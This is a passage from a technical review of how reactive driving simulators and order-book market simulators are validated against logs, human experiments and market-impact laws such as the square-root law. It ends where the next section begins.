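SMART, CATK and TrajTok have almost the same collision rates but avoid collisions in different ways. Almost a tenth of SMART's vehicle movements involved an acceleration or deceleration above 6 m/s², compared with 3.23% for TrajTok and almost none for VBD. Many of these may be jitter from joining short pieces of movement rather than emergency stops. Even so, a simulated driver who can brake harder than a real car will make a planner's short merges look safer than they are.

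In one scene, the tested car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the log. CTG's driver on the main road keeps almost exactly to the recorded path and hits the tested car. CATK's driver slows down, but not enough, and TrajTok's driver brakes in time.

Replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions, since simulated drivers that update their plans more often respond sooner when a vehicle departs from the record. The benefit varied by model because frequent replanning also lets errors build up, as it did for Wayformer in Waymo's challenge.

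The vehicle under test in ReactSim-Bench follows a fixed path and won't brake if a neighbouring vehicle doesn't give way, whereas many planners would. Some of the collisions would therefore have been avoided if both drivers had been able to react.

### Traffic around a working planner

In their nuPlan-R tests, Peng and colleagues had the same learned planner drive the vehicle under test through a set of difficult scenes with several kinds of traffic, and measured the traffic around it. One metric compares the simulated distribution of time to collision with the logged distribution, using a Jensen-Shannon measure like the one described earlier.

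| Traffic | Difference in time to collision (× 100) | Off the road | Collisions among background vehicles | Collisions with the tested vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 6.15 | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Diffusion model that doesn't react | 6.20 | 10.18% | 0.68% | 8.92% |
| Nexus, a reactive diffusion model | 1.80 | 5.53% | 0.42% | 1.75% |
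| nuPlan-R | 1.49 | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other, but they kept longer times to collision than recorded drivers and moved in less varied ways. IDM cars also hit the tested vehicle more often than the learned reactive traffic did. In one junction scene, an IDM car follows its lane centre into the tested car's path, while a nuPlan-R car adjusts its turn to leave room.

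But these scenes don't test reactions very hard. Replayed traffic, which can't react, hit the tested vehicle in 1.53% of cases, almost the same as nuPlan-R's 1.45%, so the planner can't often have done anything that required a response. The comparison of times to collision also assumes that the log is still the right target after the planner has replaced the recorded driver. If the planner follows other vehicles more closely than that driver did, realistic traffic around it should have different times to collision from those in the log. If the measures include the vehicles that nuPlan-R replays, part of its match with the log is automatic.

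*AutoWorld* reports a similar experiment. With a rule-based planner driving, the tested vehicle's collision rate was 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic and 34.5% in Nexus traffic. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. Peng and colleagues had measured only 1.75% for Nexus. The two experiments presumably used different scenes, planners and methods of counting collisions, so a rate from one can't serve as a benchmark for the other. Within *AutoWorld*'s experiment, the gap between the simulators is large with both planners.

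In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) looked for responsiveness in the planners' results instead. They scored 38 planners in replayed traffic, in CATK traffic and in SPACeR's self-play traffic. The SPACeR scores agreed less with the replay scores than the CATK scores did, which they took as a sign that SPACeR's traffic was more reactive. However, low agreement alone doesn't show reactivity, because a simulator that scored planners at random would agree with replay even less.

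### Asking people whether a reaction looks right

*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates front-camera video of what would happen if the recorded car changed lane, sped up, slowed down or stopped. Recordings don't show how other road users would have responded to these changes, so the researchers asked people to judge whether the simulated responses looked plausible.

The study used 50 cases and compared ReactDrive with five other video generators. Each of 34 raters received 20 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair started from the same recorded scene and were supposed to show the same manoeuvre. The raters didn't know which generator had made which video, and the left-right order was random. The raters completed 623 of the 680 comparisons and preferred ReactDrive for the other drivers' reactions in 598 of them (96.0%).

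Raters also preferred ReactDrive's visual quality in 91.8% of comparisons. They may have found it hard to judge a car's reaction as sensible if the car changed shape or appeared from nowhere. Wang and colleagues reply that some raters preferred another generator's picture but ReactDrive's reactions. The totals imply at least 26 such comparisons, which is some evidence that raters judged reactions separately from visual quality, but 26 is only about 4% of the study. In 13.3% of comparisons, raters thought the other generator had followed the requested manoeuvre better, so the drivers in the two videos were sometimes reacting to different manoeuvres.

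The camera angle limits the result more than any of this. When a car brakes or stops, the driver most affected is usually the one behind, and front-camera video doesn't show that driver. The study provides some evidence about reactions to a lane change, but very little about the rear-end conflicts that make replay unreliable.

Before generating the video, ReactDrive also gives the tested car's entire future path to its model of the other drivers. A simulated neighbour can therefore slow down before the tested car starts to change lane. Real drivers can't see that path in advance, and a planner chooses it as it goes, but a viewer may mistake the early slowing for smooth, considerate driving.

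### How an overly polite simulator can pass

All these tests require $y_t(x^{\text{new}}_{1:t-1})$, what real people would do after the new moves, but no log contains it. They instead measure proxies, such as whether collisions are avoided, whether movements are possible or whether a viewer approves, and a simulator can do well on each with the wrong response.

A simulator in which every driver brakes firmly to a halt as soon as the rollout begins would do very well on ReactSim-Bench, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether vehicles make progress. Under its rules, a stopped vehicle is never at fault in a collision, and it can't leave the road or drive against the traffic. Firm braking also stays below the limit of 6 m/s². Comparing the rollout with the log would immediately reveal the unrealistic stops, so the two kinds of test are more useful together than either is alone.

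A simulator whose drivers yield slightly too often is harder to detect. Suppose 90% of real drivers brake when a car merges 1.5 seconds ahead of them, while 10% hold their speed or close the gap. In a thousand such merges with real drivers, the planner would have to abandon about a hundred. If every simulated driver braked, the planner would never have to abandon a merge, so a fault in the software for aborting one would stay hidden. The simulator would still record no collisions, and it could match the log closely if the log contained no merges with such short gaps.

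Nobody knows what score a perfect simulator would get on ReactSim-Bench. The people who checked the scenes judged that reasonable driving could avoid each conflict, but real drivers are sometimes distracted or stubborn. If real drivers would crash in 5% of the scenes, a simulator that crashed in 6% would be closer to the real rate than one that never crashed. The four learned models with the fewest collisions crashed in between 14% and 15% of scenes, which could be far too often or only somewhat too often.

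An evaluator can detect some faults without knowing how real drivers would respond. One test is to start two rollouts with the same random numbers and have the tested car brake in only one. If the driver behind behaves differently before the braking starts, the simulator is using information from the future. Another test is to move a car that a lorry hides from everyone else, since nobody should react to it. Failing either test is a good reason to reject a simulator, but a simulator can pass both even if its drivers don't brake as hard, as soon or as often as people do.

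### Where the true responses could come from

Experiments can supply the human responses needed for comparison, because the researcher controls the other car and measures how people react. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which each participant and an automated car approached an intersection. The car matched the participant's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never yielded, and one decided using a model trained on encounters between human drivers. The researchers also varied who had the right of way, and recorded each participant's steering and pedal use.

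*In the driver's mind* (2024) studied overtaking in a driving simulator. Participants followed a car travelling at 45 km/h and decided whether to overtake it while another vehicle approached. The experimenters tested 24 combinations of the oncoming vehicle's distance, its time to arrival, whether it appeared to be automated, and whether it held a constant speed or made a weak or strong "nudge", a planned change of speed. A developer could test simulated drivers' responses directly by putting them in the same 24 situations and comparing how often they overtake with how often the participants did.

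To study cut-ins, *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) connects two driving simulators so that two people, or a person and a driving program, can share a road. It uses simulators because repeated cut-ins on a real road carry a high risk of accidents. But participants know they can't get hurt, and may take risks they would avoid in a real car.

Test tracks put people in real cars but offer less variety. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), drivers followed one another around a circle while one car switched between manual and automated control. A similar set-up could measure how drivers react to planned braking. However, the experimenters told the drivers to keep up with the car ahead and close any gap that opened, and also told them that one car would be switching modes. Such instructions suit a study of traffic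 waves, but they would partly determine the results of a study of how people choose to respond.

With enough trials, a developer could compare the spread of human responses to a manoeuvre with the simulated spread. If 10% of drivers refuse to give way, 400 independent trials would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. The crash rate would be much harder to estimate, because even if none of the 400 trials ended in a crash, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, which is very high for road traffic. Experiments of a practical size can therefore show that simulated drivers give way too often, but not that the simulator produces rare crashes at the right rate.

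Ordinary traffic also provides natural experiments, as long as the tested car's action had nothing to do with what the other driver could see. If a braking system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the driver behind reacts only to the braking, whereas a driver behind a car that brakes for a child may also have seen the child. A software update that changes a fleet's following distance on a known date could serve as another natural experiment, if researchers compared the same roads before and after.

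How people respond to human drivers may not reliably predict how they respond to automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's data to compare the gaps people leave when they cut in front of each kind of car. It cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. Soni and colleagues thought people were exploiting its cautious driving. The paper also cites Millard-Ball's argument that if a car always yields, the best strategy for others is to take the gap. If that is right, people will treat a bolder planner differently once they are used to it, and responses measured around the old planner will gradually go out of date.

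## Comparing simulated order flow with recorded order flow

Researchers compare simulated markets with logs much as they compare simulated traffic, but with more data and less information about who is acting. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) used 380 million order messages from one year of trading in Alphabet shares. That much data makes a histogram of spreads or order sizes very precise. But the messages don't show who sent them, so researchers can't score individual traders the way Waymo scores road users, and have to compare properties of the market as a whole.

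### Regularities of real markets

Economists use the term stylised facts for statistical patterns that recur across many markets and periods. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, compiled a catalogue of them for limit order books. Many concern the return over a period $\Delta$, which for small price changes is almost the same as the percentage change in the mid price $m$:

$$r_t \;=\; \ln m_{t+\Delta} - \ln m_t$$

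The table lists the main patterns. All but the persistence of order signs come from their catalogue.

| Property | Usual pattern in recorded markets |
|---|---|
| Direction of returns | Almost no correlation between returns more than 20 minutes apart |
| Size of returns | Heavy tails: extreme returns are much more common than under a normal distribution |
| Volatility | Clustered: large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction |
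| Spread (ask minus bid) | Narrower when trading is heavy |
| Depth at the best prices | Small quantities are the most common, with occasional very large ones |
| Order sizes | Mostly small, a few enormous, with many round numbers |
| Time between orders | Roughly exponential, lognormal or Weibull, depending on the study |
| Order signs | Persistent: buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and sell orders sell orders |

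Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and sell orders tend to follow sell orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues explain that returns remain unpredictable because real markets absorb each order's push on the price, so the price recovers and no lasting trend develops. A simulator can reproduce these runs of similar orders without this recovery. The researchers ran five neural-network order generators on five shares, and in 20 of the 25 combinations the simulated price trended more strongly than the real one.

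### Why many different mechanisms pass

Simulating thousands of traders is slow, and fitting their parameters to data requires many simulations. Platt and Gebbie (2016) write in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* that researchers therefore often skip a rigorous fit and instead show that their model reproduces well-known stylised facts. They cite a 2013 paper that described this as more or less standard practice.

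Comparisons usually start from a list of eleven facts that the mathematician Rama Cont published in 2001. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) tests its simulator on eight of them. It drops the other three, including the absence of correlation between returns, because they require long simulations that take a lot of computation. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) also uses a checklist, grouping its market-level checks into seven categories and setting an acceptance criterion for each metric.

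Simulated traders can reproduce some of these facts without having a strategy. Vyetrenko and colleagues describe earlier work in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced realistic spreads and market impact. Other random traders produced heavy tails. Clustered volatility may require traders with strategies, so the checklist still rules out some models. In Vyetrenko and colleagues' own tests, a mixed population of traders came closer to real markets than random traders alone, but significant differences remained.

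Different mechanisms can also produce the same statistic while implying different responses to the agent under test. Order signs can persist because traders copy one another or because large investors split their purchases into many small orders, and a correlation between order signs doesn't show which. A fund that starts buying will attract other buyers if traders copy one another, but it need not attract any if the persistence comes only from order splitting.

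The statistics are also insensitive to a single trader. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020), adding one new agent did not significantly change any of the stylised facts. This suggests that the simulation is stable, but it also means that we can learn almost nothing from these statistics about how the other traders responded to the new agent.

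### Fitting a population of traders

To calibrate a simulator, the developer chooses some statistics, runs it, measures how far the simulated values are from the recorded ones, adjusts the parameters and repeats.

*Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* (Jericevich, Chang and Gebbie, 2021) applied this method to a market with three kinds of trader. Liquidity providers place limit orders. Fundamentalists resemble the fundamental investors described earlier, but each keeps one valuation for the whole day. Chartists follow recent price trends. All three kinds trade through software that works like a real exchange.

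The researchers had five parameters to fit and chose nine statistics of returns, including the mean, the standard deviation, the heaviness of the tails and several measures of how returns depend on earlier ones. The recorded values came from one hour of trading in Naspers, a company listed in Johannesburg. Let $m^e$ be the list of recorded statistics and $m^s_i(\theta)$ the same statistics from the $i$-th simulation with parameters $\theta$. The mismatch is

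$$f(\theta) \;=\; G(\theta)^{\top} W\, G(\theta), \qquad G(\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(m^e - m^s_i(\theta)\big)$$

The matrix $W$ gives more weight to statistics that the recorded data determine precisely. If the statistics were independent of one another, $f$ would be the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the variance of its statistic. The researchers estimated $W$ by repeatedly resampling blocks of the recorded returns and measuring how much each statistic varied.

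They minimised $f$ with the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps several candidate parameter sets and moves the worst towards the better ones. Because $f$ has many local minima, they combined Nelder-Mead with threshold accepting, which sometimes makes a random change and keeps the result even if it is slightly worse. The whole calibration took about eleven hours.

| Parameter | Estimate | 95% interval |
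|---|---|---|
| Liquidity providers per trader of the other kinds | 5.99 | 3.61 to 8.38 |
| Price deviation at which the other traders place larger orders | 0.092 | 0.058 to 0.125 |
| Damping of order prices' reaction to an unbalanced book (higher means a weaker reaction) | 2.56 | 1.72 to 3.39 |
| Damping of order sizes' reaction to an unbalanced book (higher means a weaker reaction) | 3.38 | 2.88 to 3.89 |
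| Spread of the fundamentalists' valuations, $\sigma$ | 0.418 | 0.08 to 0.756 |

The last parameter is the least certain, and it matters a lot for testing an execution strategy. Each fundamentalist's valuation is the opening price multiplied by $e^x$, where $x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agent under test pushes the price 1% above its opening level, the chance that a given fundamentalist switches from buyer to seller is about 5% when $\sigma$ is 0.08, but only 0.5% when $\sigma$ is 0.756. So the calibration leaves this source of resistance to a large buyer uncertain by a factor of about nine. The intervals are also rough, and Jericevich and colleagues describe the whole calibration as indicative.

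The simulator also draws every trader's decision times before the run begins, so a large order can change what the traders do at their next turn but can't make them act sooner.

Even the best parameters fitted the data poorly. The kurtosis of returns, a measure of how heavy the tails are that equals 3 for a normal distribution, was 4.12 in the recording and 2,323 in the simulation. The Hurst exponent is above 0.5 for a series that tends to continue in the same direction and below 0.5 for one that tends to reverse. It was 0.23 in the recording and 0.53 in the simulation. Jericevich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model replicates the conventional stylised facts. This is true in the sense that the simulated returns had heavy tails and the order signs persisted, since stylised facts usually don't specify how heavy the tails must be.

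Platt and Gebbie had found a more severe version of the problem in an earlier model. With its default parameters, the model reproduced heavy tails and clustered volatility. They then calibrated ten of its parameters 20 times, using 2,300 one-minute prices of the mining company Anglo American. More than half of the calibrations fit about equally well but gave very different parameter values. Seven of the ten parameters had small, haphazard effects on the fit, and one parameter of a random walk had a much larger effect than the rest. They could not even determine from the data how many high-frequency traders the model should contain. The problem remained when they fitted only four parameters to the same five statistics, so it was not only a result of fitting more parameters than statistics.

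*Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), a follow-up, concluded that calibration works for parameters that describe the market's structure but remains problematic for those that describe traders' behaviour and incentives. The behavioural parameters determine how the simulated traders respond to the agent under test.

*Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) proposes keeping every parameter set that can't be rejected using the data, instead of choosing a single best one. In a test with 17 configurations and a known correct answer, the accepted configurations largely matched the true market's stylised facts, while the rejected ones differed clearly in at least one. A developer could then test the agent in each accepted configuration.

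### Why a fitted statistic can't also validate the model

If a developer adjusts the traders until the simulated kurtosis matches the log's value of 4.12, the match shows only that the adjustment worked. It isn't evidence that the simulator is realistic, because any model with enough adjustable parameters could achieve it, whether or not its traders behave like real ones.

Choosing between models by eye creates the same circularity. Coletta and colleagues trained their order generator in rounds, and after each round a person compared its prices, volumes and spreads with real ones to decide which version to keep. This is a sensible way to train a model, but those comparisons can no longer serve as independent evidence that the model is realistic.

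Testing on other days shows whether the parameters fit only the peculiarities of one period, a serious risk after calibrating on a single hour. Testing on other shares is usually a harder test. Nigmatulin and colleagues trained their generators on eight shares from 2022 to 2025 and scored them on five shares from January 2026. One of the five, the games company EA, was not in the training data. The generators matched this one unfamiliar share about as closely as the four familiar ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, their average distances from the real data were 0.17 to 0.26 for EA and 0.16 to 0.30 for the other four.

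A developer can also leave some statistics out of the fitting and use them to test the simulator. Jericevich and colleagues did not fit the relationship between the size of a trade and the immediate price change, yet it followed a power law in both the simulated and the recorded market. This is better evidence than the heavy tails, which they had fitted. However, the immediate price change depends mainly on how many shares are waiting in the order book, so it doesn't show how traders react afterwards.

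### How LOB-Bench scores a simulated market

LOB-Bench replaces the checklist with numerical distances. The simulator receives a stretch of real order messages and continues it. For both the real and generated continuations, LOB-Bench computes histograms of quantities such as the spread, the total volume on each side of the book, the time between messages and the time until a trader cancels an order. It then measures the distance between the two histograms for each quantity.

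One measure is the L1 distance, which is the same as the total variation used earlier to bound errors over a rollout. With $p_k$ and $q_k$ again the recorded and simulated shares in bin $k$, the distance is

$$L_1 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here is an invented example for the spread.

| Spread | Recorded share | Simulated share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
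| 2 cents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 cents | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 cents | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.20, and the L1 distance is half of that, 0.10. The Wasserstein distance, defined earlier for traffic, is 0.25 cents. LOB-Bench reports both, and rescales the data before calculating the Wasserstein distance so that quantities in different units are comparable.

A simulator can match the overall histogram and still be wrong in each situation, like the traffic simulator that swapped motorway and city speeds. LOB-Bench detects such errors with conditional scores. It sorts the data into ten groups by a second quantity, such as recent volatility, calculates the distance within each group and takes a weighted average. LOBS5, the best model in the benchmark, made some errors of this kind. Its spreads were too narrow early in the day and didn't widen enough in volatile periods,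 so a trading agent tested in this market would face unrealistically low costs when trading is most expensive.

Nagy and colleagues also trained a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell real sequences of order book changes from generated ones. A discriminator can find differences that nobody thought to measure. On Alphabet data, it distinguished LOBS5's sequences from real ones fairly well, scoring 0.83, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. *FlowLOB* (2026), by contrast, describes order books from deep generative models as "difficult to distinguish from real data".

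Another test compares the distributions at successive points along a rollout. Errors grew for every model, as they do in learned traffic simulators. Nigmatulin and colleagues' later study used much longer rollouts, of about 40,000 messages for the chipmaker AMD. Without any outside trader, the price in their five neural generators drifted by between 251 ticks (the smallest possible price steps) down and 9 ticks up, compared with about 1 tick in the recordings.

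The remaining test concerns the price response to single events. Nagy and colleagues divide orders and cancellations into six types, according to what the trader did and whether it moved the mid price. For each type, they calculate the average price change $\ell$ events later:

$$R(\ell) \;=\; \big\langle (m_{t+\ell} - m_t)\,\epsilon_t \big\rangle$$

The sign $\epsilon_t$ is $+1$ for events that should push the price up, such as a purchase, and $-1$ for those that should push it down. For Alphabet, the average gap between the real and simulated response curves was 2.45 with LOBS5 and 126 with RWKV-6, a model adapted from language processing.

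| Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LOBS5, which predicts the next message from past messages and the order book | All of 2022 | Best overall |
| RWKV-4 and RWKV-6, language models that see only messages | All of 2022 | Spreads too wide and orders at the wrong prices; errors grew fastest |
| Coletta, a conditional generator | Three days in January 2019 | Beat the random model on Wasserstein distance but not on L1; failed on Intel |
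| Random arrivals at measured average rates | Rates estimated from recorded data | Good on price levels, poor on timing and volume |

The data covered two shares, Alphabet and Intel. Nagy and colleagues tested the Coletta model on the three days after its training period and the others on part of January 2023. The Coletta model took a lot of computation to train and run, so it had three days of data, while LOBS5 had a year. The ranking is therefore more reliable for comparing these trained models than for comparing the underlying methods.

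The price response test uses only events that the log or the model itself produced, so the measured response includes price rises that a purchase did not cause, as in the earlier example of a fund that buys on good news. Log replay would also match the recorded response curves exactly, even though it does not react to new orders.

### When an outside trader enters

Coletta and colleagues distinguish realism in isolation, where only the model trades, from interactive realism, where an outside agent also trades. Their generator bases each order on a few features, including the spread, recent returns and the balance between buy and sell orders. Its training included market states from real data and states produced by its own orders, but none created by an outside trader.

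In one of the trading strategies designed to exploit the model, the agent kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the best bid and a sell order for 20 shares just above the best ask. The model had learned that prices tend to rise when more shares are waiting on the buy side than on the sell side, so it raised the price. The agent bought shares for ten minutes as the price rose, then sold them at a profit. Waiting buy orders in real data may reflect what traders know about a share, but the agent placed its waiting orders only to move the price.

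Another strategy exploited the fact that the model sets each order's price as a distance from the current best price on its side of the book. Suppose prices move in steps of one dollar, the best ask is $101, and the model is about to place a sell order one step above it, at $102. If the agent first offers a small quantity at $99, the model's order goes in at $100 instead. The agent can keep drawing the price down and profit from shares it sold earlier at a higher price.

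A market maker that always quoted at a fixed distance from the market earned steady profits without deliberate manipulation, although such a simple strategy should not be so reliable. Coletta and colleagues also trained an agent by trial and error, showing it only the spread and the number of shares it held. It learned a combination of the market-making and order-balance strategies. An agent trained in a simulator like this could pass every test there by exploiting the simulator's errors.

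Giving the model more features made its prices look slightly more realistic, and the researchers report that their revised models were also more robust. They did not train with outside traders or add a new way of placing orders, leaving both to future work. Their strategies can also test other simulators, because a simulator is too easy if a naive strategy makes large, steady profits in it.

Developers still do not routinely test how newer generators respond to trading agents. *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) describes TRADES, whose developers did run such a test, alongside other models that generate or predict order flow. *FlowLOB* generates whole windows of order book states rather than individual orders, so an outside agent has no obvious point at which to trade.

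### Replayed history as a control

Nigmatulin and colleagues included unaltered log replay among the models they scored with LOB-Bench's distances. Its average L1 distance from the real data was between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on the share. The five neural generators scored between 0.16 and 0.30, and replay beat all of them on every share. Replay did not score zero, presumably because the evaluator compared different stretches of real trading. On AMD, replay with an added rule for price reactions scored 0.106, better than the 0.162 of unaltered replay, so small differences between scores deserve little weight.

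The researchers then inserted metaorders into the replay. Each consisted of a hundred small orders and accounted for about 10% of market orders while it ran. They found no systematic relationship between the amount traded and the price for any of the five shares.

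## Testing how a simulated market responds to a large order

A market simulator can match recorded spreads and order sizes and still be wrong about how far an execution strategy's own orders will move the price. Developers can check this against records of real trades, whereas in traffic they usually have to run an experiment to learn how people respond to a new manoeuvre. Every day, large investors split large orders, called metaorders, into small child orders, and some brokers and exchanges record which child orders belong to the same metaorder. Researchers have averaged the price changes over millions of metaorders and found a fairly simple law. A developer can therefore send a metaorder into a simulated market and check whether the price follows the same law.

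### The square-root law

The law gives the average price change $I$ between the start and the end of a metaorder:

$$I(Q) \;=\; \sigma\, Y \left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{0.5}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of shares in the metaorder, $V$ is the number the whole market trades in a day, and $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. The amplitude $Y$ is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1.

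If 20 million shares trade each day, the fund's metaorder to buy 200,000 shares is 1% of daily volume. With a daily volatility of 2% and an amplitude of 0.5, the price rises by $0.02 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.001$, which is 0.1%, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An order four times as large would move the price twice as far, by 20 basis points. If the exponent were 1 instead of 0.5, the larger order would move the price four times as far.

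*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that most studies find a similar price impact law across markets, decades and trading strategies. The most complete test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They used nearly eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identified the trader behind every order. They treated a run of market orders in the same direction from one trader as a metaorder, and measured the law's exponent separately in 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock in one of two periods.

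The average exponent across stocks was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To see how much of this variation was noise, Sato and Kanazawa applied the same method to simulated prices that followed an exact square-root law. They got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so limited data explains most of the variation between stocks.

Investors often buy because they expect the price to rise, so some of the rise might have happened without them. If this explained the law, the exponent would probably differ between traders with good and bad forecasts. But when 1,293 active traders were measured separately, the exponent averaged 0.493, and its variation was again close to what noise would produce. The amplitude is less settled, averaging 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders, and good forecasts could be raising it.

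There is less evidence for individual American shares. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The data didn't identify traders, so Vasaikar treated stretches of mostly buying or mostly selling as metaorders. These stretches mix several investors' orders, which inflates the amplitude. Correcting for this lowered it from 0.69 to 0.34.

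Some researchers question whether the square-root law is universal. *Beyond the square root* (Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues, 2014) finds that a square root fits the impact of American metaorders well only across about two orders of magnitude in size, while a logarithm fits across almost five. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the square root works for metaorders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but that impact is closer to proportional to size between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018) reports the same kind of change in 8 million institutional trades. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law applies only to metaorders executed neither too fast nor too slowly.

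Researchers also disagree about what causes the square-root impact law. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives it from the requirement that prices stay unpredictable even though order flow is predictable, and *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) replies to that argument.

### The partial fall after trading stops

When a large buyer stops buying, the price usually falls part of the way back, which researchers call relaxation. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) studied more than 8 million American metaorders and found that about two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the first day. The impact kept shrinking for about 50 trading days and levelled off at around half of that level. A peak of 10 basis points would therefore fall to about 6.7 by the end of the first day and eventually to about 3.3.

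These figures are harder to measure than the peak, because institutions that buy today tend to buy again tomorrow, and the later purchases hold the price up. Bucci and colleagues had to estimate this effect and remove it. Zarinelli and colleagues also found an average of two thirds, but the level depended on the metaorder's duration and its share of trading.

Relaxation may also explain the square root. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds that a single child order's effect on the price fades in proportion to the inverse square root of time. If each child order pushes the price up by one unit and its effect fades in this way, the total after $N$ equally spaced orders is

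$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \;\approx\; 2\sqrt{N}$$

The exact total is 8.6 units for 25 orders and 18.6 for 100, so four times as many orders have about twice the effect. If the effects never faded, the totals would be 25 and 100, and the exponent would be 1. In a simulated market without relaxation, the price is therefore likely to rise too steeply during a metaorder and fail to fall afterwards.

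### Sending 100 child orders into a simulated market

Nigmatulin and colleagues built the LOB-Impact Benchmark to run this kind of test on any simulator that generates order messages. They applied it to the five neural generators described earlier, on five Nasdaq stocks: AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and EA.

The first phase runs the generator with no outside trader to check whether prices drift or trend by themselves, which could be mistaken for market impact in a careless test. All 25 combinations of generator and stock failed this phase. In the worst case, Alphabet's price drifted down 879 ticks in a single rollout. Unaltered log replay passes this phase perfectly even though it cannot react to anything, so a second phase has to disturb the market.

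The second phase starts each rollout with a stretch of real messages and then injects a metaorder of 100 child orders, each a market order of the median size for that stock. Between child orders, the generator produces enough messages to keep the metaorder at 10% of all market orders. On AMD, about 2.3% of messages are market orders, so roughly 400 generated messages contain nine of them, and the injected order is the tenth. The full metaorder lasts about 40,000 messages on AMD, compared with 12,000 on EA and 73,000 on Alphabet.

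The benchmark runs every metaorder once as a purchase and once as a sale, and combines the two price changes:

$$I \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I_{\text{buy}} - I_{\text{sell}}\right)$$

Suppose a generator's price drifts down by 20 ticks regardless of any order, and a metaorder moves it by 30 ticks in the direction of the trade. The price then ends 10 ticks up after a purchase and 50 ticks down after a sale. Half the difference between these two changes is 30 ticks, so the drift cancels out. It would not cancel completely if the metaorder changed the drift.

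A third phase tests relaxation by injecting ten child orders, then running the generator without adding more for ten times as long as the injection took.

Each phase uses 1,024 rollouts in each direction, spread over 20 trading days. The number of days matters because rollouts from the same day share its market conditions. With fewer than five days, the confidence intervals were often narrower, but they contained the full-sample estimate only 40% to 68% of the time.

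### Separating the order book from the model's reaction

The benchmark runs each 100-order metaorder a second time, with the same starting data and random seeds, to measure how much of the impact comes from removing orders from the book and how much from other traders' reactions. In this blind run, the matching engine still fills the injected orders, but the simulator leaves them out of the generator's two inputs, the message history and the state of the book. The generator therefore continues as if the metaorder had never happened, much as the other traders do in log replay. Any price change in the blind run comes from the mechanics of the book, so the extra change in the ordinary run comes from the generator's reaction.

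If the price moves 42 ticks in the ordinary run and 2 in the blind run, the ratio is 21, and about 95% of the movement comes from the reaction. S5-120M, one of the generators, had a ratio of 21 on AMD. The benchmark requires at least 3.

The exponent alone couldn't have shown that the generators were reacting. Nigmatulin and colleagues also tested replays that used simple hand-written rules to move the price after an order. These replays contained no model of other traders, yet their exponents on AMD were 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural generators. The blind run shows that the generator produced a reaction, but not whether the reaction is realistic.

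### Checking the estimator

The benchmark first tests whether any law of the form $I = a\,q^{\delta}$ fits the results, where $q$ is the share of daily volume traded so far. It tries exponents $\delta$ from 0.05 to 1.5 and finds the best-fitting $a$ for each. If the market responds to the order, one exponent fits clearly better than the others. Otherwise, they all fit about equally well with $a$ close to zero, as happened with unaltered replay. The benchmark reports an exponent only when it finds such a law.

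To check the method, the researchers added artificial responses with known exponents between 0.5 and 1.0 to the noisy replay data. At amplitudes like those of the neural generators, the estimated exponents were at most 0.11 too low. In 500 trials with no added response, the method never detected one.

These checks make false positives unlikely, but the benchmark may miss realistic responses. One of the altered replays, the Propagator, has a built-in price response that fades. Its amplitude on EA was 0.93, well within the normal range for real markets, but the measurement did not meet the benchmark's reliability requirements. The measurement on Alphabet, where the amplitude was 0.46, did not meet them either. The benchmark might therefore need more rollouts to judge a good generator on these shares.

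None of the 13 simulators in the study, including the replays with fading responses, passed the square-root test. The estimator can recover an exponent of 0.5 from artificial data, but it is still unknown whether a complete simulator can pass with these settings.

### Results for five generators on five shares

All five neural generators responded to the metaorder on all five shares, each time moving the price at least three times as far as in the blind run. The last column of the table shows how much of the peak impact remained at the end of the silent period.

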